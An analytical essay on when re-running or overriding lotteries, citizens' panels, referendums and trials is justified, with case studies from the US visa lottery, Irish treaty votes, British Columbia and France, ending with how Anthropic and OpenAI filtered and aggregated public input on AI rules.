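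The guarantee is looser when an organiser fills the list by drawing panels independently. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) calculates that with 1,000 volunteers and a list of 10,000 panels, there is at least a 99% chance that nobody's probability of selection shifts by more than 2.5 percentage points. A 2.5-point shift would be large for someone who began with a 5% chance, but a typical shift for her would be about 0.2 points.

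Volunteers who check only their own chances may not notice which people the list groups together. Suppose two supporters and two opponents of the city's car-free centre volunteer for two seats. A list with one panel of both supporters and one of both opponents gives everyone a 50% chance, and so does a list of the four possible mixed pairs. But the first list guarantees a panel that agrees from the start, and the second guarantees a divided one. Recent methods therefore spread the lottery over as many different panels as they can. *Maximally Random Sortition* shows that publishing a list does not undo this, as long as the organiser fills the list by independent random draws. Outsiders need to be able to check those draws as well as the final one.

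### Traits outside the quotas

Rejecting a panel before it meets is formally outcome-blind, because the panel has not yet voted. But the organiser may be able to predict which way a quota will shift the vote. If car owners and non-owners vote as they did on the city's first panel, a new panel with 60 people without cars will produce 58% support, and one with 40 will produce 47%. An organiser who has seen a survey broken down by car ownership could therefore change the likely majority by including or omitting a car-ownership quota.

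If she has to choose the quotas before sending any invitations, she can't adjust them to the pool, but she can still make a forecast. There is also no neutral default, because organisers usually set quotas for gender, age, education and whatever else is relevant to the issue, and someone has to decide what is relevant.

She might hope that the usual quotas will balance the panel on other traits too. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, published in September 2026, Yusuf Hakan Kalayci and colleagues tested whether they do, using concern about climate change as the trait. From a pool of 1,151 UK survey respondents, they drew 250 panels of 40 people under each of four rules and compared the members' levels of concern with those of the whole pool. They measured error as the share of seats that would have to go to people with a different level of concern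 for the panel to match the pool.

| Rule for drawing the panel | Average error | Equivalent number of seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw without quotas | 0.0939 | 3.8 |
| Quotas for seven demographic traits | 0.0945 | 3.8 |
| Quotas for the same traits and political party | 0.0910 | 3.6 |
| Quotas for the same traits, party and climate concern | 0.0353 | 1.4 |

The demographic quotas, which covered traits such as age, education and region, did not help at all. Adding a party quota made little difference, even though 69% of Green supporters in the pool were very concerned about the climate, compared with 15% of Reform UK supporters. Labour's 355 supporters included 159 who were very concerned and 158 who were fairly concerned, so a quota for Labour seats leaves the mix of these two groups to chance. Kalayci and colleagues also tried panels of 20 to 80 people with stricter and looser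 quotas, and again found no consistent benefit from demographic or party quotas.

The experiment compared panels with the pool itself, so the quotas could reduce only chance error. In a real assembly, quotas also have to correct for differences between volunteers and the public. If graduates volunteer more often and worry more about the climate, an education quota could bring the panel's opinions closer to the public's. The experiment does not test that effect, and none of its panels met or voted. It does show that a panel can meet a long list of quotas and still be no more balanced than a random draw on a trait the quotas omit.

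An explicit quota solves this problem but gives volunteers a reason to lie. If few climate sceptics volunteer, each has a high chance of a seat, so a volunteer who is worried about climate change can improve her odds by claiming to be a sceptic. The city has no way to check this claim, whereas it could check car ownership against official records. Flanigan and Volić note that keeping selection chances as equal as possible helps to prevent such misreporting.

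### Members who drop out

Months often pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members drop out. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos and colleagues compared dropout rates across 25 assemblies, three in the United States and 22 in Canada. Dropout was more common among the young, the least educated, members of racial minorities, Indigenous people and those with less permanent housing. Likely causes include illness, childcare problems and last-minute work, which are harder for people with fewer resources to overcome. Since volunteers also tend to be older and better educated than the public, dropouts can bring back part of the skew that the quotas removed.

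Organisers often keep alternates to fill empty seats. They have to choose the alternates before they know who will drop out, because by the first day it is too late to recruit anyone for an event lasting several days. Some organisations select an entire second panel, while others add extra members from groups where they expect dropouts.

Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's probability of dropping out. Their program simulates many possible sets of dropouts and chooses the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests on data from real assemblies, the program kept panels closer to their quotas than the usual methods did and used fewer alternates.

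However, this method leaves out the lottery. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, note that if one set of people is best, the program always selects it. On real pools, it often gave some volunteers a 100% chance of selection. Their own method lets the organiser set a minimum and a maximum chance for every volunteer, and allows for many people dropping out together, for instance because of bad weather. They found that the closer those two limits are, the further the panel tends to end up from its quotas after dropouts. A city that has promised equal chances must therefore decide how much imbalance it will accept.

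These methods deal with people who never arrive. It is harder to correct for a member who leaves after the first weekend because she dislikes the direction of the discussion. An alternate would not have heard the same speakers, and the departure depends on what the panel seems likely to conclude. If the organiser makes a special effort to replace only those who leave from one side, her correction is effectively outcome-dependent, even though nobody has voted.

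### Many groups, one kind of question

The best way to learn how much a re-run might change a result is to put the same question to many groups. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. They compared each jury's verdict with the judgments its members had made before deliberating.

When juries set an amount of money, their verdicts were systematically higher than the median of the figures their members gave before deliberating. Schkade and colleagues call this a severity shift and attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. When jurors instead rated how severe the punishment should be, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. Schkade and colleagues also found that individuals' dollar awards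 were erratic and that deliberation made awards more so.

A court that disliked one of these awards could not remove the severity shift by calling another jury, because the same asymmetry would affect that jury too. Taking the median of many verdicts would make the awards less erratic but would not remove the shift. Whether the shift is an error depends on whether the jury is supposed to report its members' initial views or what people think after hearing the arguments.

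Deliberative polls provide a second body of evidence, because their participants talk in small groups. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 21 of these polls. They treated each group's discussion of each issue as a separate case, which gave them 2,601 cases. They looked for three patterns that critics of deliberation had predicted:

- homogenization, in which members' opinions become more alike;
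- polarization, in which a group's average opinion moves towards whichever extreme was already nearer;
- domination, in which opinions move towards those of socially advantaged members.

A single group can show any of these three patterns by chance, so the researchers studied the distribution across all the groups. They found that none of the patterns was routine or strong. One of the researchers was Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll.

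Several differences between the mock juries and the deliberative polls could explain the contrast. A jury has to agree on one verdict, while participants in a deliberative poll each answer a questionnaire afterwards. The polls also have trained moderators and balanced briefing papers. A city that asks its panel to agree on the size of a driving charge may therefore get results closer to the juries' than a city that collects individual votes on a yes/no question.

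Groups in deliberative polls can reach different conclusions even if the polls show no general pattern. If half the groups move 10 points towards the closure and the other half move 10 points away from it, the average change is zero, but a panel's result would still depend on which kind of discussion its groups happened to have.

### Separating the draw from the discussion

Two panels may disagree because the lottery picked different people or because similar people had different discussions. If $R$ is a panel's result and $M$ is its membership, the variation between panels has two parts:

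$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\operatorname{Var}\big(E[R\mid M]\big)+E\big[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid M)\big]$$

The first part is the variation due to the draw, which is how much results would differ between memberships if each group could hold its discussion many times and report the average. The second part is the variation between discussions among the same people. Nobody can observe it directly, because 100 residents who have spent two weekends together cannot start again as if they had never met.

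Randomly assigning members to tables gives an indirect measure of their influence on one another. The tables then differ at the outset only by chance, so if people at the same table end up more alike than chance would explain, they have probably influenced one another. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) develops a statistical method to measure persuasion within small groups and applies it to a large randomised experiment. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to the quality of the arguments. These changes may therefore depend partly on luck, since one table may include someone who makes a strong case that nobody makes at another.

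In the earlier example of ten tables of ten, a correlation of 0.1 between votes at the same table multiplied the variance of the panel's result by 1.9. If influence at the tables causes all of that correlation, it accounts for 0.9 of the 1.9, or nearly half of the variance between panels. The 0.1 is only an illustration, but an organiser who records votes by table could estimate the real figure.

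Comparing tables still cannot show the effect of anything the whole panel shares, such as an unusually persuasive engineer who speaks to all 100 members. Measuring that effect requires separate panels, and two are too few to measure it well.

Asking members for their opinions at the start also helps. Suppose support rises from 44% to 58% on the first panel and from 42% to 46% on the second. The final gap is 12 points, but only 2 existed before the discussions. The other 10 arose during the process, although the draw may still be partly responsible if it gave the first panel more members who were open to persuasion.

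### When a second panel disagrees

If the city's first panel votes 58 to 42 and its second votes 46 to 54, chance alone can easily explain the gap, so the gap doesn't by itself show that either panel went wrong. If residents would be evenly divided under the panel's conditions and members vote independently, two fair panels of 100 will differ by at least 12 points about 10% of the time. With the table effect in the example above, this rises to about 24%.

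A gap between 58% and 30% would be much harder to explain, because even with the table effect it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The organiser should suspect that the invitations, the briefing or public opinion had changed between the two panels. She would need to examine both panels, because she could not tell from the gap which one is further from the target.

The second panel is not a better guide just because it came later. If both panels followed the same rules and aimed to estimate the same thing, their pooled result of 52% has a margin of error of about 7 points, or nearly 10 with the table effect, so together they don't show which side has a majority. The organiser could reasonably give the second panel more weight if it had better recruitment or a fairer briefing. But she should be willing to do the same if the second panel had voted 58 to 42 and the first 46 to 54.

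Two panels that agree can also mislead, because comparing them cannot reveal an error they share, such as a missing quota or a one-sided briefing.

This all assumes that the panels are estimates. If the council had given the first panel the power to decide, a different vote from a second panel would show only that another fair draw and discussion could have led to a different decision. The council would have accepted that possibility when it chose to decide by lottery.

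## Lotteries, referendums and assemblies that were re-run or overridden

When an authority voids a draw, repeats a vote or rejects an assembly's proposal, it normally gives a reason. One way to test the reason is to ask whether the authority would have given it if the result had gone the other way. The record of a single case cannot settle this, because the opposite result never occurred, but it can show which rule was in force, whether the reason appeared before or after the result, and which side the correction helped. Sometimes there is also a similar earlier vote for comparison, with the same defect and the opposite result, which the authority let stand.

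### A visa lottery that was not random

Each year the United States offers 50,000 diversity visas to people from countries that have sent it few immigrants. Congress requires the State Department to issue them "strictly in a random order", so the department holds a lottery and lets the winners, about 100,000 people, apply for a visa. Under its regulations, the department numbers the entries for each region, has a computer put the numbers in random order, and selects winners in that order.

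For the 2012 lottery, the department used a new program to order entries randomly. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit found in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012) that the program "didn't randomize". It took entries almost exactly in the order they arrived, and 98% of the winners had applied on the first two days of a 30-day entry period. If entries had arrived evenly, a random draw would have taken about 7% of winners from those two days.

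The results went online on 1 May 2011. The next day, before the department had noticed the pattern, a Ukrainian who had lost wrote on an immigration message board that all the winners seemed to have applied on 5 or 6 October. The department closed the website on 5 May and announced on 13 May that the results were void. By then 22,316 people had seen that they had won, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Smirnov v. Clinton*. Some had quit their jobs, sold land, or married so that a partner could emigrate with them.

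David Donahue, the official in charge of visas, said in a statement reprinted by Horn Affairs (2011) that the results "did not represent a fair, random selection". This is one of the clearest execution failures in public records. His objection would have applied to any winners picked in this way, there is no sign in the record that the department preferred one group of entrants to another, and it redrew from the original entries without accepting new ones.

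Even so, the result prompted the check. If the program had taken every 150th entry in order of arrival, the selection would have been just as unlawful, but the winners would have been spread across the month and perhaps nobody would have complained. An organiser who audits only when a result looks odd will miss failures like this. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) found that the program's developers had tested only whether it applied the regional limits and picked the right number of people, not whether the order was random.

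Some of the disappointed winners sued, arguing that their selection was random in the dictionary sense because nobody had intended it. This argument has some force, since no entrant in October could have known that applying early would help. The district court replied that the law requires a random process, not just a result that someone can describe as random. Most entrants had no chance of being selected. The winners also argued that they had followed the rules, but so had everyone else who entered, more than 19 million people by the district court's count.

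As a compromise, the plaintiffs suggested that the department keep the 22,000 and draw only 78,000 more. That would have spared the people who had already changed their lives, but it would also have reserved more than a fifth of the places for people who had applied early and happened to check the website in its first few days.

The court dismissed the case on 14 July 2011, and the department published the new results the next day. The plaintiffs had put the chance of winning again at about two-thirds of 1%, so roughly 150 of the 22,316 would win again. A year later the appeals court upheld the decision. It called the failure "regrettable" but found negligence at most, and said that taking the places back would be at least as unfair to the people who had won the redraw.

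### Ireland's second votes on Nice and Lisbon

On two occasions, Ireland rejected a European treaty and then approved it 16 months later, although nobody had found a fault in the original count. Only a referendum can amend the Irish constitution, and a simple majority is enough, whatever the turnout. A 1987 Supreme Court ruling left it unclear which European treaties require an amendment, so governments have generally put them to a vote, as Costello (2005) explains in *Ireland's Nice Referenda*. Because these treaties take effect only when every member state has ratified them, an Irish No blocked them for everyone.

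| Referendum | Turnout | Yes votes | No votes | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, June 2001 | 34.8% | 453,461 | 529,478 | 46.1% |
| Nice, October 2002 | 49.5% | 906,317 | 534,887 | 62.9% |
| Lisbon, June 2008 | 53.1% | 752,451 | 862,415 | 46.6% |
| Lisbon, October 2009 | 59.0% | 1,214,268 | 594,606 | 67.1% |

Critics said that the Irish government was making people vote until they gave the right answer. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (De Búrca, 2011) counts three occasions on which a member state, under outside pressure, voted again on a European treaty after rejecting it. Two were Ireland's votes on the Nice and Lisbon treaties, and the third was Denmark's vote on the Maastricht Treaty, which it had rejected in 1992. France and the Netherlands did not vote again after rejecting the proposed European constitution in 2005, but governments put much of its content into the Lisbon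 Treaty, on which only Ireland held a referendum.

Supporters of another vote on Nice pointed to the low turnout, a campaign of only three weeks, and widespread confusion about the treaty. These would have been equally good reasons to doubt a narrow Yes, but earlier Irish referendums suggest that the government would not have acted on them. Costello notes that ten days before the 1998 referendum on the Amsterdam Treaty, more than half the electorate said they did not have enough information to judge it. The treaty passed, and there was no second vote. In 1996 an amendment restricting bail passed with a turnout of about 29%, lower than for Nice, and that result also stood.

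The government's better reply was that new terms had made the second Nice referendum a new question, which was partly true. The treaty's text was the same, and European leaders at a summit in Seville merely declared that it did not threaten Ireland's military neutrality. But the constitutional amendment on the ballot had changed. Referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Twenty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill, 2002* gives the new clause, which bars the state from joining a European common defence. The clause gave people who had voted No to protect neutrality a legal safeguard that the 2001 proposal lacked.

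For Lisbon, the government obtained guarantees on tax, abortion, education, the family and neutrality. In the *Presidency Conclusions* (Council of the European Union, 2009), European leaders promised to write these into a protocol, but one that would "clarify but not change" the treaty, so the guarantees were weaker than they sounded. De Búrca thinks they amounted to little more than a statement of how to read the treaty, and finds it far from clear that the EU's Court of Justice would follow them. European leaders also agreed that every country would keep a member on the European Commission, the EU's executive. This was a real concession, because the treaty would otherwise have allowed a smaller Commission.

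It is hard to tell how much the new terms mattered. No votes on Nice rose slightly, from 529,478 to 534,887, while Yes votes doubled. The extra Yes votes seem to have come more from supporters who had stayed at home in 2001 than from opponents who had changed their minds, although totals cannot show how any individual voted. The Nice figures therefore give little support to Rose's claim, in *Voting once or voting twice*, that Irish voters gave up their anti-treaty views once the government made a better case.

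The Lisbon figures support him better, because the No vote fell by about 268,000. But FitzGibbon reports in *The Second Referendum on the Treaty of Lisbon* that unemployment roughly doubled between the two votes, from 6.2% to 12.9%, and that both sides expected the economy to decide the second. The Yes side had also learned from its defeat, and campaigned more on Ireland's place in Europe than on the treaty's text. Atikcan (2015), in *Asking the public twice*, finds that Yes campaigners in both Denmark and Ireland stressed the concessions they had won and the risks of another No. The later vote may have measured opinion under different conditions, as with a panel that gets a new briefing.

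Still, a repeated referendum differs from a repeated panel in two ways that favour the Irish government. With a million or more people voting, almost none of the change can be due to chance in who was selected. The government also went back to the same electorate that had voted No, which could have done so again, as Norwegians did when they rejected membership of the European Community in 1972 and of the EU in 1994. The later Irish votes are best understood as new decisions that replaced the old ones, which Ireland's constitution allows. They did not show that the original results were mistaken.

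The charge of unequal treatment still holds, because the government chose when to ask again and stopped asking once it got a Yes. Some of that imbalance comes from the treaties. A country can easily reconsider a No, which leaves the old rules in place, but a later vote at home cannot simply cancel the obligations to other states that a Yes creates. Still, this difference does not justify citing low turnout only after a defeat.

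Rose proposes writing a second referendum into the law before the first one takes place. Voters would approve a change in principle, the government would work out the details, and voters would then accept or reject them. He thinks this would have forced British ministers to negotiate more realistically after the 2016 vote to leave the EU. Only a vote for change would need confirmation, so his scheme also treats the two sides differently, but everyone would know this before they voted.

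### British Columbia's 60% threshold

British Columbia set an unequal rule of this kind in advance. In 2004 the Canadian province convened a citizens' assembly to review its electoral system. The assembly had 160 randomly selected members, including a man and a woman from each of the province's 79 electoral districts. After nearly a year of study and hearings, they voted 146 to 7 to replace first-past-the-post with a form of the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several legislators.

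The assembly could only recommend a change. A law passed before the assembly reached its conclusion required the change to win 60% of the vote in a province-wide referendum and a majority in at least 60% of the districts. In May 2005 it won majorities in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7% of the total vote, so it failed.

The government followed the published rule when it kept the old system, so it did not override the result. The rule itself is open to objection, because it allowed 41% of voters to block a change that 59% wanted. The usual justification is that a change to the electoral system needs broad support, but this assumes that the existing system does not need the same support. Still, the legislature set the threshold before the vote, so it could not have chosen 60% to defeat a result of 57.7%.

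The government then acted less even-handedly. It decided that a majority of nearly 58% was too large to ignore and scheduled another referendum for May 2009. It kept the same threshold but changed the question from yes or no to a choice between two named systems. It also paid for campaigns on both sides and published a map of the proposed new districts.

If the proposal had passed with 60.1% in 2005, the government would have been committed to introducing the new system, and opponents could hardly have obtained another vote by pointing out how close they had come. A close result therefore counted as a reason to vote again only when the proposal narrowly failed. Support fell to 39.1% in the second vote, which shows that even an outcome-dependent re-run can go against the side it was meant to help.

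Neither referendum shows whether the assembly was wrong. Its members had spent months comparing electoral systems, unlike most voters. If the assembly's vote was an estimate of what an informed public would choose, then its 146 to 7 result and the 39.1% referendum result measured different things. The law did not have to settle which result was better, because it gave voters the final decision.

### France's climate convention and the promise of "no filter"

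The French government had only a promise from the president to follow, and no such law, when it convened its Citizens' Convention for the Climate. In April 2019, after months of protests that had begun over a fuel tax, Emmanuel Macron announced an assembly of 150 citizens chosen by lot. Their task was to find socially fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. He promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum, or straight into regulations.

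The members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Eight days later Macron accepted 146 of them and refused three, calling the refusals his "jokers". He turned down a 110 km/h speed limit on motorways, a 4% tax on large dividends, and a new preamble to the constitution. He said that the tax would discourage investment and that the preamble risked placing the environment above civil liberties. By his account, he had told the members in January that he might use such jokers, before they had agreed on their proposals but well after the original promise. That warning set the number of proposals he could refuse but not the grounds for refusing them.

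These reasons are about the content of the proposals, so we would not expect Macron to have given them if the members had recommended the opposite. For example, he would not have cited the effect on investment as a reason to reject a vote against a dividend tax. A president may reject advice because he disagrees with it, and Macron did so openly and in his own name, without claiming that the members were unrepresentative or that the convention had made a procedural error. The problem was that he had promised to pass on the proposals without filtering them.

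The promise covered only sending proposals to parliament, not adopting them. The convention had asked for an end to domestic flights by 2025 on routes with a good alternative taking less than four hours. The government filtered this proposal, by any ordinary meaning of the word, when its bill cut the limit to two and a half hours before parliament had debated it. By contrast, Macron sent parliament a proposal to put the environment into the first article of the constitution. The two chambers could not agree on the wording, and the government dropped the plan in July 2021. The amendment's failure did not break a promise, because parliament had made none to the 150.

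The number of proposals that survived is disputed because many survived in a weaker form. For example, the members had asked for a crime of "ecocide", but the 2021 climate law created a lesser offence with the same name. A government can count that proposal as adopted even though the people who wrote it consider it refused. In February 2021, the members met to grade the government's response and gave its treatment of their proposals an average of 3.3 out of 10.

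The recorded dates, drafts and speeches can establish that the government changed the proposals and what reasons it gave, but not what would have happened to a more cautious set. If the members had asked only for measures that ministers already favoured, Macron might have sent every one to parliament unchanged. He would then have appeared to keep his promise, although it had never been tested.

### Who may ask for a new trial

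A legal system cannot improvise in this way each time a verdict looks wrong. Courts openly treat trials as imperfect, so they have written rules on who may ask for a new trial, on what grounds and by what date.

In American federal courts, either side in a civil case has 28 days after judgment to request a new trial. The judge may also order one on her own initiative within that time, but she has to state her reasons. One accepted ground is that the verdict went against the clear weight of the evidence. This ground concerns the content of the verdict. It is a legitimate reason to re-run an imperfect procedure, which aims at a correct result but can miss it.

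Under Rule 33 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, only the defendant can ask for a new trial. He has 14 days after a guilty verdict, or three years if he has new evidence. A prosecutor who thinks a jury wrongly acquitted someone cannot ask for another jury. The rule fails the test of whether the same reason would work for both sides, but lawmakers chose this imbalance in advance because they consider a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal. The Irish government never announced a comparable principle for treating a mistaken No as worse than a mistaken Yes.

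A breach of the rules does not automatically lead to a new trial either. American courts disregard "harmless" errors, which are those that did not affect anyone's substantial rights. This stops a losing party from winning a new trial by finding a trivial slip in the transcript, as an organiser might search a panel's records for a reason to re-run it after an unwelcome vote. But a few errors are so basic that courts do not ask whether they changed the verdict. If prosecutors kept people off the jury because of their race, an appeals court will reverse the conviction even if another jury would probably have convicted too. The people who voided the visa lottery reasoned similarly and did not ask whether a proper draw would have picked better immigrants.

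After Ireland's 1995 referendum legalised divorce, the Supreme Court had to decide which kind of error it faced. The Yes side had won by 9,114 votes out of more than 1.6 million. A week before polling, the court had ruled that the government's spending of public money on the Yes campaign was unconstitutional. Opponents asked the court to set the result aside. Costello reports that it refused because voters had known about the breach when they voted and there was no evidence that it had affected them. The margin was about half a percentage point, so an effect large enough to reverse the result could easily have gone undetected. The court was asking the losing side to prove what would have happened without the breach, which cannot be determined from the record of a vote.

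American courts also generally bar jurors from testifying about their deliberations to undermine their own verdict. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court applied this rule even to claims that jurors had drunk heavily and taken drugs during a trial. The rule has exceptions for outside influence and, since 2017, for clear statements of racial bias. It hides some real failures, but without it losing parties would have a strong incentive to pursue jurors for evidence of a flaw, which any long discussion among twelve people is likely to contain.

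England has slightly relaxed its ban on retrying people after an acquittal. Since 2005 the Court of Appeal has been able to order a new trial for certain serious crimes if there is new and compelling evidence and a retrial is in the interests of justice. The first person convicted under this law, Billy Dunlop, had confessed to a murder years after being acquitted of it. Prosecutors need the written consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions to apply, and may apply only once for each acquittal.

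## How AI companies corrected the public input they collected

An AI company that asks the public how its models should behave chooses the questions, sets the rules for handling the answers and decides which of them to adopt. It doesn't have to convince a court, as English prosecutors do when they want to retry an acquitted defendant. Two companies have described these decisions in enough detail for outsiders to follow. Anthropic ran *Collective Constitutional AI* in 2023 and published it in 2024, and OpenAI reported on *Collective alignment* in August 2025.

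### Screening the participants

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, wanted to see what constitution the public would write. A constitution is Anthropic's name for a list of principles used in training a model. During training, an AI system compares possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic already had a constitution of 58 principles, and the researchers wanted to train one model on each list and compare the models.

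The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, which balanced the sample by age, gender, income and geography but could not balance it by race. In pilots, an unfiltered sample had submitted too much spam, and attempts to teach people about the topic had not solved the problem. So the researchers added two screening questions, one about topics people had discussed with friends or family in the past month and one about news they had read in the past four months. They invited only people who named generative AI or ChatGPT in both answers.

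Anthropic assumed that this would not bias the sample much, because Pew had found that 58% of Americans knew of ChatGPT in March 2023. That is weak support, because 42% did not know of it, and far more people would know the name than would have recently read and talked about the subject. People who follow AI may also want different things from it. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, 54% of Americans who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it at work.

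The researchers added the filter because of spam, before the main vote, so they were not trying to escape an unwelcome result. But it changed the target population from American adults to American adults who follow AI. That may have been an improvement if participants were there to judge what good rules would be, since informed people might judge better. But if they were there as a sample of the public, reweighting could not repair the damage, because the filter left no responses from the excluded group to give more weight to.

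### Removing statements before the vote

The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers wrote 21 seed statements to start them off, because people in the pilots without seeds had been confused and proposed things outside the project's scope. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could submit their own.

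Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which moderators kept 275. The moderators followed criteria that the researchers had set beforehand, based on existing Polis guidelines. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and statements too badly phrased to understand. Where they could, they reworded a statement instead of deleting it, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users". Moderation removed about three-quarters of the statements, but the ideas in the duplicates remained. Anthropic does not report how many statements were removed for each reason, so it is hard to tell how much the moderators' judgment affected the result.

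Moderators had the most room for that judgment when they removed statements as irrelevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything, and a new constitution would not have given it one. That was true, but the same reason would not have removed the opposite statement, because a model that cannot report crimes can easily obey a rule against reporting them. Removing statements as infeasible therefore tends to exclude demands for new behaviour and keep demands for restraint, even when the people removing them have no preference between the two.

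Removing the statement from the vote also meant that nobody learned how many participants wanted the model to report crimes. The researchers could have kept it in, published its level of support and explained why they could not act on it. That figure would be useful now because what is feasible has changed. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, describes models that take increasingly consequential actions in the world, and developers of such models have to decide when the models should report a crime.

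The moderators do not seem to have used irrelevance as an excuse to remove odd opinions. The final principles still include choosing the response with "the least jealousy towards humans" and choosing the one that is "more convenient".

The seed statements may have mattered more than the moderation. Anthropic thought they were unlikely to have made a material difference, since participants had 275 statements to vote on and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the seeds. But at least nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the final list, alone or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine were based on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants did vote for them, and somebody would probably have proposed a rule against endorsing torture and slavery anyway. Still, Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* reports that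 the two constitutions share roughly half their concepts, and some of that overlap comes from statements the company supplied.

Other seed statements failed, including one that told the AI not to act as if it were giving official medical or legal advice. Two rules in Anthropic's own constitution resemble that statement, but the public constitution has no similar rule, and the researchers did not add one.

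### Ranking statements by agreement across groups

The researchers could have kept the statements with the most support overall. They used group-aware consensus instead, a measure that the designers of Polis had developed. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map so that people who vote alike are close together, then divides them into opinion groups. It found two. The score of a statement $s$ is

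$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

where $G$ is the set of groups and $P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$ is the estimated probability that a random member of group $g$ agrees with the statement. A score of 1 means that everyone in every group agrees, and a score of 0 means that nobody in at least one group does.

Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants and the other 20%. If 95% of the large group and 60% of the small group agree with a statement, its overall support is 88% and its score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. A statement that 86% of each group supports has 86% support overall but a score of 0.74, so it ranks higher.

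A small group's dissent therefore lowers the score as much as a large group's, whereas poststratification weights each group by its share of the population. Group-aware consensus is meant to protect minorities from the majority, which is a standard of fairness separate from the vote count. It does not estimate what most Americans want. Many people would accept that standard, and if participants had been told about it before the vote, it would have been one of the procedure's rules. Anthropic does not report when the researchers chose it.

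The rule tends to remove statements that divide the groups. Two opposing seed statements written by the researchers failed for lack of consensus, one putting the common good before individual rights and the other putting individual liberty before collective welfare. Without statements like these, the constitution gave little guidance on trade-offs, and Anthropic acknowledges that it left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The apparent agreement in the final list is partly a product of the rule, although participants did agree on most statements (the median statement scored 0.70).

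### A cut-off borrowed from the company's constitution

The researchers also had to decide how far down the ranking to go. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas by their count, so they took statements from the top of the public's list until they had the same number. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. Because they had not adapted their training method, they thought it more likely to work on a constitution of similar length and density. Similar lists would also make the two models easier to compare. They wrote that there was no "true" reference point, and mentioned alternatives such as matching the number of principles, or keeping every statement and using the higher-scoring ones more often in training.

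Anthropic's constitution determined how many of the public's ideas could be included, but not which ones, so the company could not have used this rule to remove a popular idea it disliked. But the cut-off was close to the median, where small differences in score decided which statements were included, and the scores were not precise to the three decimal places given. If the 38,252 votes were spread evenly over 275 statements and two equal groups, about 70 people in each group voted on each statement. A statement with 85% support in both groups would then score 0.72, with a margin of error of about 0.10. Another 1,002 participants would probably have agreed on the most popular statements but produced a somewhat different set near the cut-off.

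Three researchers then merged similar statements. They worked independently and settled their differences by consensus. Ten statements about objectivity became four principles, and 13 about honesty and accuracy became eight. The researchers merged statements so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had typed it without seeing one another's statements. But repetition can also show how much people care about an idea, and Anthropic's own constitution uses the word "harmless" six times.

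The final list had 75 principles. Anthropic warns that the choices behind it introduced "researcher degrees of freedom", also known as forking paths. The researchers tried to limit this by using a numerical ranking and changing participants' wording as little as possible. They also released the anonymised data and the code, so anyone can check which principles would make the list under a higher cut-off or a simple majority rule, though not how the statements that moderators removed before the vote would have fared.

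The results gave Anthropic little reason to interfere. The model trained on the public constitution scored 72.3% on a general knowledge and language test, against 72.4% for the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, and 85.6% against 85.2% on school mathematics. It also showed less social bias in all nine categories the researchers tested. If the public model had been more biased, the researchers would have had to choose between the public's principles and their own idea of a good model.

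### How OpenAI compared people with its rules

Before running its own public input exercise, OpenAI funded experiments by other teams, offering ten grants of $100,000 each in May 2023 for democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI reported in January 2024 that many of the teams had found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. If opinion shifts that quickly, two panels can disagree even though each was accurate on the day it met. OpenAI also reported that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and that majority voting could produce results that a small group strongly opposed.

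For its 2025 exercise, OpenAI started from its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all able to read English. They did not read the Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the ideal response. OpenAI had chosen the prompts and generated four responses to each, three of them meant to cover a realistic range of opinion. The participants ranked the responses and explained their choices.

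To find out where people disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI also needed to know how the Spec would rank the responses, so it had an AI model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, rank them according to the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

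The 80% figure measures how often participants agreed with one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI notes that the ranker's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Where the Spec is vague, the ranker may have ranked responses that people tend to like higher, making the Spec seem closer to public opinion than it is. OpenAI also warns that a different model could interpret the rules differently.

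OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the fully automated loop, a reasoning model:

1. examined the rankings and explanations where participants and the ranker disagreed;
2. proposed changes to the Spec that might bring the two closer;
3. tested the proposals with the ranker and selected those that improved agreement with the participants.

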